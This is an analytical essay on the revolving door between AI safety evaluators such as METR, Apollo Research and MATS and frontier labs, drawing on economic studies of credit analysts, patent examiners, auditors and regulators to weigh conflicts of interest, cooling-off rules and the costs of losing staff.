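Korbak's influence inside OpenAI ended in a single meeting, but METR published further work on the company on 22 October, three weeks after news of the dismissals broke. In November, Apollo Research described its own four-month pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI had evidently not cut off outside evaluators altogether, but METR and Apollo may have done much of this work before October, so their publications can't show whether access has become harder to get since then.

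METR can cope with losing a contact better than an employee can cope with losing a job. It has other staff who know OpenAI's systems, doesn't take OpenAI's money, and can publicly object if the company denies it access. Korbak can speak publicly too, but he no longer has access to the models, and anything confidential he learned at OpenAI presumably remains confidential.

Even evaluators who have a right to see a lab's monitoring system need somebody inside who will explain it and tell them when they are looking in the wrong place. Suppose OpenAI gives METR a new contact who saw what happened to Korbak. That person may answer every question accurately but volunteer nothing. METR would then have the same formal access but learn much less, and a donor reading its next report might not notice.

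Written policies can be temporary too. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. METR and Karnofsky had helped design that kind of policy from outside the company, and Karnofsky later led the removal of the promise while working there. But Anthropic still has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and the safeguards it had already introduced. The laws in California, New York and the European Union that built on such frameworks are probably even more durable, because no company can repeal them.

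Anthropic would still have to publish Risk Reports if Karnofsky left, until someone changed the policy again. Kwa would take his understanding of OpenAI's research with him if he left, but he could share only what the company had allowed him to publish. His own deadline fits this limit, since it depends on what his team makes public rather than on what he learns.

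## Does the prospect of a lab job weaken an outside evaluator's judgement?

When Thomas Kwa left METR to study recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, one commenter argued that if working at METR is a good way into a lab, METR's remaining staff have a reason to write reports and forecasts that labs will like.

An evaluator makes many small judgements, such as whether to call a safeguard inadequate and how much space to give an ambiguous result. Someone who hopes to work at the lab one day might settle a few of these in its favour without noticing.

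But a lab may want to hire people who are good at finding its mistakes. In that case, ambition should make evaluators more rigorous, because rigour shows their skill. Kwa already knew the manager who recruited him, and said the manager had mostly discussed technical points about his modelling. Kwa also criticised OpenAI in public the day before he started there, but he already had the job, so this is weak evidence of how people behave while they still want one.

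No study of AI evaluators settles this question. Economists have studied the same problem among credit-rating analysts, patent examiners, bank regulators and auditors, who also judge organisations that may later employ them. They call such moves the revolving door.

### Favours to future employers

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) used other agencies' ratings of the same companies as a benchmark. They found that departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and that these ratings became less informative about credit quality. There was no sign that the same analysts inflated other companies' ratings, so they were not simply lenient by temperament.

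Stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, show a similar pattern. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found bias in analysts' profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations in the last year before they joined a company they covered.

The most detailed evidence of favours comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, the law firms that filed them and the firms that later hired examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing easy applications. The result also held when comparing each examiner's decisions on a future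 employer with the same examiner's decisions on other firms, so the hiring of lenient examiners does not fully explain it.

An examiner might still approve a firm's applications and later join it for an innocent reason, such as admiring its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore checked whether examiners were also lenient towards firms they might have hoped to join but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the examiner's eventual employer. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

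Examiners also seem to have granted patents for weaker inventions to firms that later hired them. These patents received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. By comparison, Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the inflation that Cornaggia and colleagues found in credit ratings as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

The leniency towards neighbouring firms is a problem for anyone who judges evaluators by which staff have left. If staff favour several possible employers but join only one, or none, a list of actual moves will miss most of the bias.

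### Rigour as a way to get hired

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, also studied credit-rating analysts, but found that accuracy helped them get hired. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundles of many loans) issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27% of the analysts went on to prestigious investment banks that sold such products. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later had to correct each rating, and compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks in a given period, an increase of 5.5 percentage points from about 7%.

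Talented analysts might be both more accurate and more employable, even if the prospect of a bank job had no effect on how hard they worked. Kempf therefore looked at what happened when such a job became more likely. One test used abrupt changes in the banks' demand for staff, and the other used moves to banks by colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different products. The two tests imply that a one standard deviation increase in the chance of a bank job made an analyst's ratings 38% to 44% more accurate.

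An earlier version of the study, Kempf (2017), explains the incentive with a short model. An analyst on a fixed salary chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into her ratings. The effort costs her *C(e)* and gives her a probability *p(e)* of a bank job, which would be worth *ΔEU* more to her than staying. She does best at the point where

*C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔEU*,

which means that a little more effort would cost her exactly as much as it would add to her prospects. The more the bank job is worth, the harder she works.

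This conclusion depends on what banks look for in analysts. If they hired the friendliest ones, a bigger pay gap would encourage friendliness. So we can't tell from the gap between METR's pay and a lab's which way evaluators will lean. In the model, effort also matters most when an analyst has about an even chance of an offer, and less as the offer becomes certain. If labs would hire almost anyone from METR, its staff would gain little by being more rigorous or more lenient.

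Kempf also found some favouritism. Generous ratings did not improve an analyst's overall chance of joining a bank, but rating one bank's products generously did improve the chance of a job there. She still thinks accuracy mattered more, partly because analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating.

Research on bank regulators also counts against the simplest version of the worry. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer should have left at those times.

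Lucca and colleagues think "regulatory schooling" fits this better, meaning that regulators learn complicated rules and banks pay for that knowledge. They admit that the test is crude, because it tracks how workers move across states and years and would miss favours by individual officials. Schooling may also lead regulators to prefer complicated rules, which make their knowledge more valuable. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. People who design such methods could gain, even unintentionally, from making them hard for a lab to follow without hiring an expert.

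Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after such a hire, firm-specific swings in the firm's share price were about 7.5% smaller than average. The firm also tended to borrow less. Neither change appeared when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm.

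This is some of the best evidence from any industry that people who move from oversight into a company make it safer. But a firm may hire a former regulator to help it carry out an earlier decision to take fewer risks, and that decision would then deserve much of the credit. Shive and Forster also found little sign that regulators had been lenient with the firms in the two years before or after the hire. They could see only public enforcement, so they concluded that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

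### Why the studies disagree

Kempf noticed that the answer tends to depend on which moves a study counts. Studies of people who joined an organisation they had personally judged usually find bias, while studies that count every move into an industry usually find that being strict doesn't harm a career and may help it. Both can be true of the same person, since an analyst may rate twenty banks carefully to build a reputation but be lenient with the one she expects to join.

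The studies also differ in how well they separate leniency from good judgement. A bond eventually pays or defaults, so a researcher can check whether a generous rating was right. Kempf points out that nobody knows the ideal level of strictness for a regulator, which makes it hard to say whether a bank hired someone for skill or for bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann had to use citations as a rough measure of whether a patent deserved approval.

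AI evaluators are often in the regulator's position. If METR judges that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and none happens, METR may have been right or just lucky. Other findings are easier to check, such as when an evaluator gets an AI agent past a lab's monitoring and can show the lab exactly how. The hope of a lab job might therefore encourage evaluators to look harder for flaws they can demonstrate, but make them more generous in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

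In principle, a researcher could study AI evaluators as economists have studied analysts. They could compare METR's opinion of a model with Apollo Research's, or the work of METR employees who later joined a lab with that of colleagues who stayed. But Kempf could trace each of her 24,406 ratings to an analyst, whereas METR publishes few reports, often with several authors, and companies redact some of them. A reader can't tell who softened a sentence, or why.

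### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

Kempf's most reassuring finding probably doesn't apply to AI evaluators. The analysts she studied could usually join a bank they weren't rating, but there are so few frontier labs that METR has assessed almost every one that might hire its staff. The studies of credit-rating analysts and patent examiners who joined organisations they had judged are therefore a closer match for METR's situation than the broader studies of bank regulators.

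In other ways AI evaluators are better protected. A patent examiner decides largely alone, since supervisors mostly approve the decisions with little scrutiny. One METR employee would find it harder to bias a report that several colleagues had written and checked, though this protection is weaker if the colleagues all hope for lab jobs too. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply explicit deals, because unspoken understandings and social norms would produce the same pattern.

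AI evaluators also have much less power than bank regulators. A regulator can shut a bank down, so the bank has good reason to seek favour with regulators or hire people who understand them. METR has no legal powers and depends on labs for access, so labs have less need to tempt METR's evaluators with jobs.

METR described how needing this access affected its work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and many careful organisations would leave out a weak and marginal claim. But the need for access would have given METR reason to make the same choices even if none of its staff had ever wanted to work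 at a lab.

Dependence on labs may distort evaluations more than the hope of a job does. Kempf similarly thinks the revolving door was unlikely to have been a major cause of bad ratings in the 2008 financial crisis, and she points to research on other causes, including that the companies selling the debt paid for the ratings. Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market price for the work, whereas METR takes no money from them.

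### When a former colleague is on the other side

The hope of a job is a problem before someone leaves an evaluator, but research on auditors, who check companies' accounts, suggests that another problem can begin afterwards. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former audit partners and abnormal accruals*, studied companies in 1998 and 1999 that had a former partner of their current audit firm as an officer or director. These companies had larger abnormal accruals, which are the non-cash parts of reported profit that a standard model can't explain. They were also unusually likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts. Both are possible signs that managers have manipulated the accounts.

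Geiger, North and O'Connell (2002), in *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, found much the same among companies that had hired a senior finance executive directly from their auditor. The comparison companies had hired theirs from elsewhere, in some cases from other accounting firms, so the difference seems to come from the link with the company's own auditor rather than from a general habit among former accountants. Neither study proves that the audits became laxer, because companies that want flattering accounts may seek out executives from their auditor.

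Geiger and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, both identified by an American standards board. The former auditor knows how the audit firm tests the accounts and may be able to get around the tests. The auditors who remain may also be reluctant to challenge a former colleague they like or respect.

Both could happen in AI. A former METR researcher would know which tests METR prefers and could help a lab prepare for them. Kwa's work at OpenAI concerns the speed of AI research, which METR also tracks, so his old colleagues may one day have to check his figures. Because they know he is careful, they could be less likely to look for mistakes.

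### Rules on changing jobs

Since an ethics ruling in 1991, auditors have had to withdraw from a client's audit while considering a job with that client. US federal law also requires officials to withdraw from a matter while negotiating for a job that creates a conflict of interest, according to Open Casebook's *Chapter 12 Revolving Doors*. Under a similar rule, Hanna Reyes, the invented evaluator who reviewed a lab's risk report while interviewing there, would have had to tell her manager and pass the review to a colleague.

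Recusal has few drawbacks, but it starts late, only once an evaluator and a lab begin discussing a job. The patent examiners were lenient even to firms that never hired them, and many had presumably never discussed a job with those firms. Recusal can also be awkward for a small team. If one of the six METR employees inside Anthropic began talking to Anthropic about a job, recusal would remove a sixth of the people with access.

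A cooling-off period goes further by requiring someone to wait before joining a company they have judged. The best-known example is section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. It bars an audit firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior financial officer used to work for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the new audit begins. The company must either wait a year to hire the person or find another auditor.

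The same rule would work badly for AI evaluators. If someone who had recently assessed a lab for METR became that lab's head of safety, METR would have to stop assessing the lab. A company that loses its auditor can hire another large accounting firm, but few organisations can do what METR does. A lab could also get rid of a strict evaluator by giving one of the evaluator's employees a senior job. A rule for AI evaluators should therefore restrict the person who leaves and let the organisation keep assessing the lab.

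Even then, a delay may not prevent a corrupt bargain. Geiger and colleagues note that a company could reward a helpful auditor with a consulting contract during the waiting period. They also told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that they couldn't test whether the restriction would work.

Disclosure and review are two other remedies, and both leave people free to take any job. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a credit-rating agency must disclose when an analyst joins a company whose debt they helped to rate, and must review the analyst's work. METR could do the same by listing where its former staff have gone and which assessments they worked on, and by asking a colleague to reread the most recent assessments. The list would also give researchers the data they now lack.

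Disclosure can't rely on the person looking for a job. Stock analysts in the United States had to reveal in their research reports if they were seeking work with a company they covered. *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* describes a search of hundreds of reports by analysts who later made such a move, which found no disclosures of the conflict. An evaluator would do better to ask its staff before each assessment whether they are talking to labs about jobs, and publish the answers itself.

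People arriving from labs need rules too. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research in which regulators favoured their former employers, though less as time passed. That supports temporarily keeping someone like Joe Benton from judging Anthropic, while letting him tell colleagues what to look for.

### What the evaluators require of their own staff

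METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest, but the policy summary on its website doesn't cover what happens when a lab approaches an employee about a job. Donors can check for this in the full policy, which METR publishes separately.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) is more specific about money. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of Apollo's evaluation of it, and Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result. The published norms don't cover talks about a job or a waiting period before joining a company. An employee who expects a lab to offer them a job with shares may have a larger financial interest in it than one who already owns shares, but the norms don't specify whether an expected offer counts.

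Staff at the UK AI Security Institute are civil servants, so the British government's general rules on outside appointments apply to them. Under these rules, officials who leave may need approval for a new job, and the government can impose conditions or a waiting period. These rules are closer to a cooling-off rule than anything in METR's summary or Apollo's norms. Staff can still join a lab later, as Tomek Korbak did when he moved to OpenAI.

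### The cost to recruitment

Strict rules on moving to a lab could deter the people an evaluator most needs. Geiger and colleagues describe a standards board that decided in 2000 against a cooling-off period for auditors, partly because it feared that accounting firms would struggle to attract good recruits. Kempf's results suggest a further drawback, since analysts who can no longer move to a bank may put less effort into their ratings.

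Government employees value the freedom to leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 22 million US federal employees, who face restrictions on later jobs once their salary passes a threshold. Salaries bunch just below the threshold, as they would if people were giving up pay to avoid the restrictions. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same pattern among congressional staff after a 2007 law barred the better-paid ones from lobbying their old employers for a year.

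Even so, few people seem to avoid government work because of such rules. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the federal study, reports an estimate that tighter restrictions would reduce the supply of workers by only 0.14%. Removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, so on these figures the rules do a little good while deterring very few workers.

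Rules to protect evaluators' independence would probably make it harder for METR to recruit and keep staff than for the federal government. The government can recruit from millions of people, most of whom will never get an offer worth several times their salary. METR needs some of the same few specialists as the labs, and many of them could join a lab straight away. After Wall Street reforms meant to make stock analysts more independent, 31.1% of the star analysts who left investment banks' research departments went to hedge funds and similar investors, up from 24.1% before, according to an article from the Cato Institute.

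A narrow rule would put off fewer people. Kempf favours a rule that bars analysts only from joining companies they have recently rated, rather than a general ban. Under a rule like that, someone at METR who had spent the past year assessing Anthropic could still go straight to Google DeepMind. California, where several of these organisations work, generally won't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining another company, so an organisation there might have to pay departing staff to wait. If a senior evaluator costs $500,000 a year, a six-month wait on full pay would cost $250,000. The organisation could recover much of that by asking for six months' notice instead and giving the person work unrelated to the lab they are about to join.

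## Who would have done the work otherwise, and what the nonprofit loses

Whether a move into a lab does any good depends largely on how much better the mover does the job than the next-best hire would have, and on how much the former employer loses. No one has measured either well for AI safety researchers, so donors have to rely on what trainees say about their own careers, what employers say about hiring, and what economists have learned about engineers, lawyers and small German firms.

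### What MATS alumni said in 2024

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of these alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Among those who replied, 78% were doing alignment work, including 49% in jobs or internships and 29% who were researching independently.

About two-thirds of MATS's respondents had published alignment research during or after the programme, most often as a LessWrong post. MATS also asked whether this work would have happened without the programme, and 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who saw a one-in-five chance that the work would not have happened could honestly answer "possibly". A tenth said MATS had brought the work forward by more than six months, and only 8% said it had made the work much better.

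The largest claims concerned new organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says much the same on the MATS website, explaining that the programme let the founders get to know one another and watch each other work before committing. The respondent who founded Timaeus, another research organisation, was more cautious and thought its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo alone could be worth more than most of the other outcomes in the survey.

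MATS first reported that five alumni, or 7%, were working on AI capabilities (making models more powerful), but later corrected this to one in 72, or 1.4%. Two of the five had not completed any of the four programmes, and two others had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting those two late answers would give three in 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it had left out other late answers too.

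MATS still listed all three people. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator for AI safety start-ups. With numbers this small, one or two people can triple the percentage.

MATS told a reader that the alignment category generally included safety jobs at frontier labs. The 78% therefore counts people at Anthropic together with people at Redwood, so a donor can't use it to work out how many trainees the labs hired.

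### Why alumni surveys flatter a programme

More than half of the alumni didn't reply to the survey. If none of them were doing alignment work, the true figure would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. It is probably below the 78% found among those who replied, since people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

Self-attribution causes a different problem, because respondents had to guess what they would have done without the programme, and many were grateful to it. One called it the most significant event of their life apart from reading a set of essays. Other answers were less flattering. One alumnus said they would otherwise have spent more time learning to code. Another said they would probably not have gone into technical research, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

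Coefficient Giving's surveys have a similar weakness. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), by one of its grantmakers, reports that Coefficient Giving asked people in 2020 and 2023 what had most influenced their careers. In 2023, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation funded by her team among their top four influences. But Coefficient Giving had chosen people who were already doing work it considered valuable, or who seemed likely to. The survey missed people who went through the same programmes and then did something else. An influence may also have been important without being necessary, because another programme might have had the same effect a year later.

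A better test would compare the people MATS accepted with those it narrowly rejected. Ryan Kidd of MATS has said it accepts about 15% of applicants and that many of the rest are very proficient, including some with experience in AI safety. He thinks that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with other researchers and hope a mentor answered their emails. If most of the people MATS narrowly rejected get safety jobs within a year or two anyway, it can claim credit for saving its alumni time, but not for their whole careers.

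### MATS's newer figures

MATS has grown quickly since the survey. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, it reported 446 fellows so far and said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another announcement, MATS explained that the 80% referred to people who had graduated before 2025. By September 2026, its web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* listed 631 participants since late 2021, with 75% of alumni working in alignment, transparency and security.

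The newer figure seems to include recent graduates, who have had less time to find work, so the drop from 80% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that people are leaving the field. The website lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among alumni employers, as well as METR, Redwood and the UK AI Security Institute, but doesn't give numbers for any of them.

A web page with no named author does appear to give numbers for labs. It covers MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents. In its table, the share of each cohort working at a frontier lab ranges from 50% to 100%. For the newest cohort, the table puts all 18 respondents at frontier labs and 94% of them at AI safety organisations. The written summary omits this result and describes most respondents as working for AI safety nonprofits or companies. The summary also puts connections and credentials first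 among the benefits alumni thought they got from MATS, while research skills are at the top in the table.

The table also fits badly with MATS's own follow-up of one cohort. The extension phase of its fifth programme had 36 participants in 2024, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Most of the cohort had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded, although one person had taken a technical job outside safety at a lab. Three of the 18 had no work. The unsigned table puts 100% of that cohort's respondents at frontier labs, but that is only four people. Donors should ignore the column until MATS publishes job titles and employers. The page's warning is sound, however. It describes the respondents as unusually engaged and successful, and treats the results as an upper limit on what MATS achieved.

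### Would training help if half the trainees worked on capabilities?

Some people object that safety training supplies labs with staff who make models more powerful. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* answered with a hypothetical example that starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. If a programme trains 1,000 more people and half go into each kind of work, there are 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, a ratio of 7 to 1. The commenter thought that a half-and-half split was very pessimistic, and that even this would be an improvement.

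A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, *W*, in researcher-years. With *C* capabilities researchers, that takes *W/C* years. If there are *S* safety researchers, the safety work done by then is

*S × W/C*.

If all that matters is how much safety research gets done before dangerous AI arrives, the ratio is the right measure. When *W* is 100,000, dangerous AI arrives after ten years without the programme, by which time safety researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of work. With the programme, it arrives almost six months sooner, but they have done nearly 14,300.

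First, the ratio leaves out those six months. Legislators, treaty negotiators and outside evaluators also need time, and training more safety researchers doesn't give them any. Second, the ratio sets far too low a standard. If it starts at 10 to 1, a programme could send ten people into capabilities work for every one it sent into safety without changing the ratio, and few donors would fund such a programme.

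The argument also treats all capabilities researchers as equal. Someone who trains frontier models at Anthropic probably speeds up dangerous AI more than someone who generates images for an advertising company. If each of the 500 new capabilities researchers did ten times as much as the average to hasten dangerous AI, they would count as 5,000, and the adjusted ratio would be 10 to 1 again. Founders are an even more extreme case. Another commenter suggested that earlier efforts to recruit people to AI safety had contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and if so, had probably done more harm than good. Habryka and the Coefficient Giving grantmaker both replied that anyone who counts that harm must also count the wider movement that takes AI risk seriously.

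Finally, the example assumes that none of the 1,000 trainees would have worked in AI otherwise. In a 2023 post, MATS argued that most of its participants would have. The typical participant was a postgraduate in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If 400 of the 500 people who went into capabilities would have done so anyway, the programme added only 100 people to that field. The same correction applies to the other 500, some of whom would have gone into safety anyway.

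It can also be hard to say which side of the ratio a person belongs on. One commenter worried about alignment methods that work well enough to make today's models more useful but fail on much more capable ones. People who develop such methods call themselves safety researchers but may still speed up capabilities. Habryka would sort programmes by whether they send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or places that reward helping others understand it. By that test, placing someone in a safety job at a lab could count against a programme.

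In 2023, MATS estimated that one more typical participant working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because many capabilities researchers did work with little bearing on dangerous AI. In the 2026 discussion, someone from MATS put the figure closer to 100, while allowing that ten was reasonable. These are guesses from an organisation with a stake in the answer, and the later figure is more favourable to it.

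More usefully, the same person said that MATS's records of alumni careers show eight people in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. At that ratio, the programme does net harm only if the average person it adds to capabilities work does more than eight times as much harm as the average person it adds to safety does good. That seems unlikely for most jobs, though perhaps not for a senior post in pretraining. The 2024 survey implied a ratio of about 56 to 1. To explain the difference, alumni may have moved into capabilities work since then, those already there may not have answered the survey, or MATS may have drawn the categories differently.

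### Who is next in line for the job

The next-best candidate for a junior post is probably almost as good as the person who gets it. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. They said there were many talented juniors but a severe shortage of senior people who could supervise them. Most of the 2024 cohort wanted jobs at frontier labs and didn't get them, which is consistent with this.

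Junior candidates aren't necessarily interchangeable, because an employer who can't tell two of them apart in advance may still find, two years later, that one was far better. Interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether someone can do independent research or only performs well under close supervision. They therefore relied heavily on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted colleague who had.

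According to the interviews, labs treat safety research and building safety measures into products as separate roles, and fill the second mostly with engineers they already employ. The next-best candidate for the second kind of role would know the company's code better than any newcomer from a nonprofit. To be the better choice, the newcomer would have to know more about which safeguards to build and how they fail.

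AI agents are also changing who would have done the work otherwise. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years. A nonprofit that claims credit for placing a junior programmer at a lab may soon have to explain why the lab couldn't have given the work to an agent and a senior engineer.

Patent research suggests where a mover's advantage is likely to be largest. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. New employers were more likely to build on knowledge from the engineer's old company if they were less tied to their existing approach, if the engineer's expertise was far from their own, and if the engineer worked outside their main areas of technology.

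By this reasoning, a philosopher such as Carlsmith may bring Anthropic more new knowledge than another alignment researcher would, since Anthropic already has plenty of alignment researchers. The finding about main areas is less encouraging for donors. New knowledge seems to take hold most easily outside a company's main areas, but people who worry about AI risk mostly want to change how a lab trains and releases its main models.

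The nonprofit sector's loss also depends on where the next-best hire was working. Suppose OpenAI hires an evaluator from METR, and its second choice was at Apollo Research. METR loses someone, but Apollo keeps someone it would otherwise have lost. A donor who funds both should count only the difference between the two losses. If the second choice was a security engineer at a bank, the field of independent evaluators is one person smaller than it would otherwise have been.

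### What it costs a small employer to replace someone

Resignations are a poor guide to what an employer loses, because people often leave when something is already wrong. In *How Substitutable Are Workers*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) instead compared about 34,000 German firms with fewer than 30 employees where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where none had. To exclude deaths after a long decline, they left out anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for a long period in the previous five years.

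After a worker died, the remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. If the firm could easily have hired an equally good replacement, the death would not have affected what it paid everyone else. The increases went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, perhaps because their work had depended on that person.

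Jäger and colleagues used a model of how firms set wages to infer that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. Surveys of what firms spend on recruiting and training usually put the cost at about one month's pay. Those surveys leave out the value lost when a firm can't fully replace an experienced worker, and what it then pays to keep everyone else. Replacement costs were higher where few people had the right skills. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers* (2017), a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the example of a biomedical firm, which can replace an engineer more easily if other biomedical firms are nearby.

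Safety nonprofits are small and have very few candidates to recruit from, so their losses are probably towards the high end of the range. For a researcher on $300,000 a year, the full range would be $195,000 to $834,000. This is a rough guide at best, because the German workers earned about €27,000 a year on average, and a worker who dies can't give notice or train a successor.

The nonprofit's loss also differs from the field's. Suppose Hanna Reyes's old employer replaces her with someone from a second nonprofit, which then hires from a third. Each organisation pays to recruit and train someone, and the chain ends only when one of them hires from outside the field or straight from a training programme. The field has then lost one experienced evaluator and gained one beginner, while several people have moved into jobs they may not be quite ready for. Programmes such as MATS make the last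 hire easier, but they can't quickly produce an evaluator with Reyes's experience.

### Ties that outlast a departure

A researcher who moves to a lab can still talk to former colleagues, and several studies suggest that former employers benefit. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, examined about 42,000 patents from 154 semiconductor firms and found 450 cases in which an inventor had moved from one of these firms to another. After losing an inventor, a firm became more likely to cite the patents of the inventor's new employer. The study controlled for alliances between the two firms, hiring in the opposite direction, the similarity of their technology and how often the first firm had previously cited the second.

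Corredoira and Rosenkopf suggest two explanations. Former colleagues may keep talking, or those who stayed may pay more attention to a company that a friend has joined. The second could happen even if the mover never revealed anything confidential.

The effect was strong when the two firms were far apart and weaker when they were close together, because neighbouring firms already had other ways to learn about each other. METR already has many contacts at labs, so losing one more person to a nearby lab probably teaches it little that it couldn't have found out anyway. An institute far from the labs, with few contacts inside them, might learn more.

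Patents are also public, whereas much of what METR would like to know about a lab is confidential, so the effect may be weaker for evaluators.

Contacts can bring in work as well as knowledge. In *Gone but not lost*, Somaya, Williamson and Lorinkova (2008) studied patent lawyers who moved between law firms and Fortune 500 companies. They argued that a law firm may gain when one of its lawyers joins a client, but that losing one to a rival is more harmful. *Perhaps you should promote the poaching* (2010), a blog post about the study, reports that it covered 123 law firms and 109 companies and found a potential benefit when clients did the hiring.

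Somaya and Seth Carnahan later studied how the same kind of move affects rival firms. According to the University of Illinois, they found that when a client hired one former employee of a competing law firm, it gave about 11% less patent work to the firm it had been using. The drop was about 50% at clients with high staff turnover, where newcomers probably have more say. A law firm lost very little if its own former employees also worked at the client.

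A lab is like a client in that it decides which evaluators to let in. A former METR employee at OpenAI might help METR get access, or keep it after a quarrel. But the lawyers' friends moved work from one firm to another without creating more. If METR gets a place inside a lab that Apollo Research would otherwise have had, METR recovers some of its loss, but the public gets no additional scrutiny of labs. An evaluator that owes its access to an old friend also has a conflict of interest to disclose, whereas a law firm can accept a client's favour without embarrassment.

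Losing staff may also help a nonprofit recruit. *Advantages of Losing Employees to the Competition*, from the McDonough School of Business, describes a study of large American law firms over nine years. A firm whose employees left for higher-status positions could become more attractive to applicants. Something similar may happen to METR when its staff go to OpenAI, though some of the new applicants would come because they wanted a lab job later.

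Some employers never recover from losing staff. Corredoira and Rosenkopf cite earlier research on Silicon Valley law firms, which were more likely to close after losing partners to other firms, and on Dutch accounting firms, which were at greatest risk of closing when people left in groups for a firm nearby. Most frontier labs and safety nonprofits are within a few miles of each other in the San Francisco area or London. A lab that hires a nonprofit's whole monitoring team may damage it much more than if the same people had left one at a time over several years.

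### A senior researcher and a trainee

*Rethinking the 'War for Talent'*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, advises managers who lose an employee to consider where the person is going and whether what they know is generic or specific to the company. A safety nonprofit should also consider whether other people's work depends on the person who is leaving.

A hypothetical nonprofit has three senior researchers, each of whom supervises three juniors. One senior leaves for a lab, and the nonprofit takes nine months to find a successor, so it loses nine months of senior work. If the three juniors get half as much done without a supervisor, it also loses thirteen and a half months of junior work. Its other two seniors can't take over all the supervision, since interviewees told MATS that quality falls when one person mentors too many people.

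The lab gains much less than a whole researcher's work, because it would have hired somebody anyway. If the mover is 20% better than the runner-up and stays for four years, the lab gains the equivalent of just under ten months of work. On these numbers the move does more harm than good, unless a month of safety work at the lab is worth more than twice as much as a month at the nonprofit. It could be, for example if the mover can improve the safeguards on a model that hundreds of millions of people use. A longer stay also makes the move look better, because the nonprofit's loss mostly ends once the successor is settled, while the lab's gain continues.

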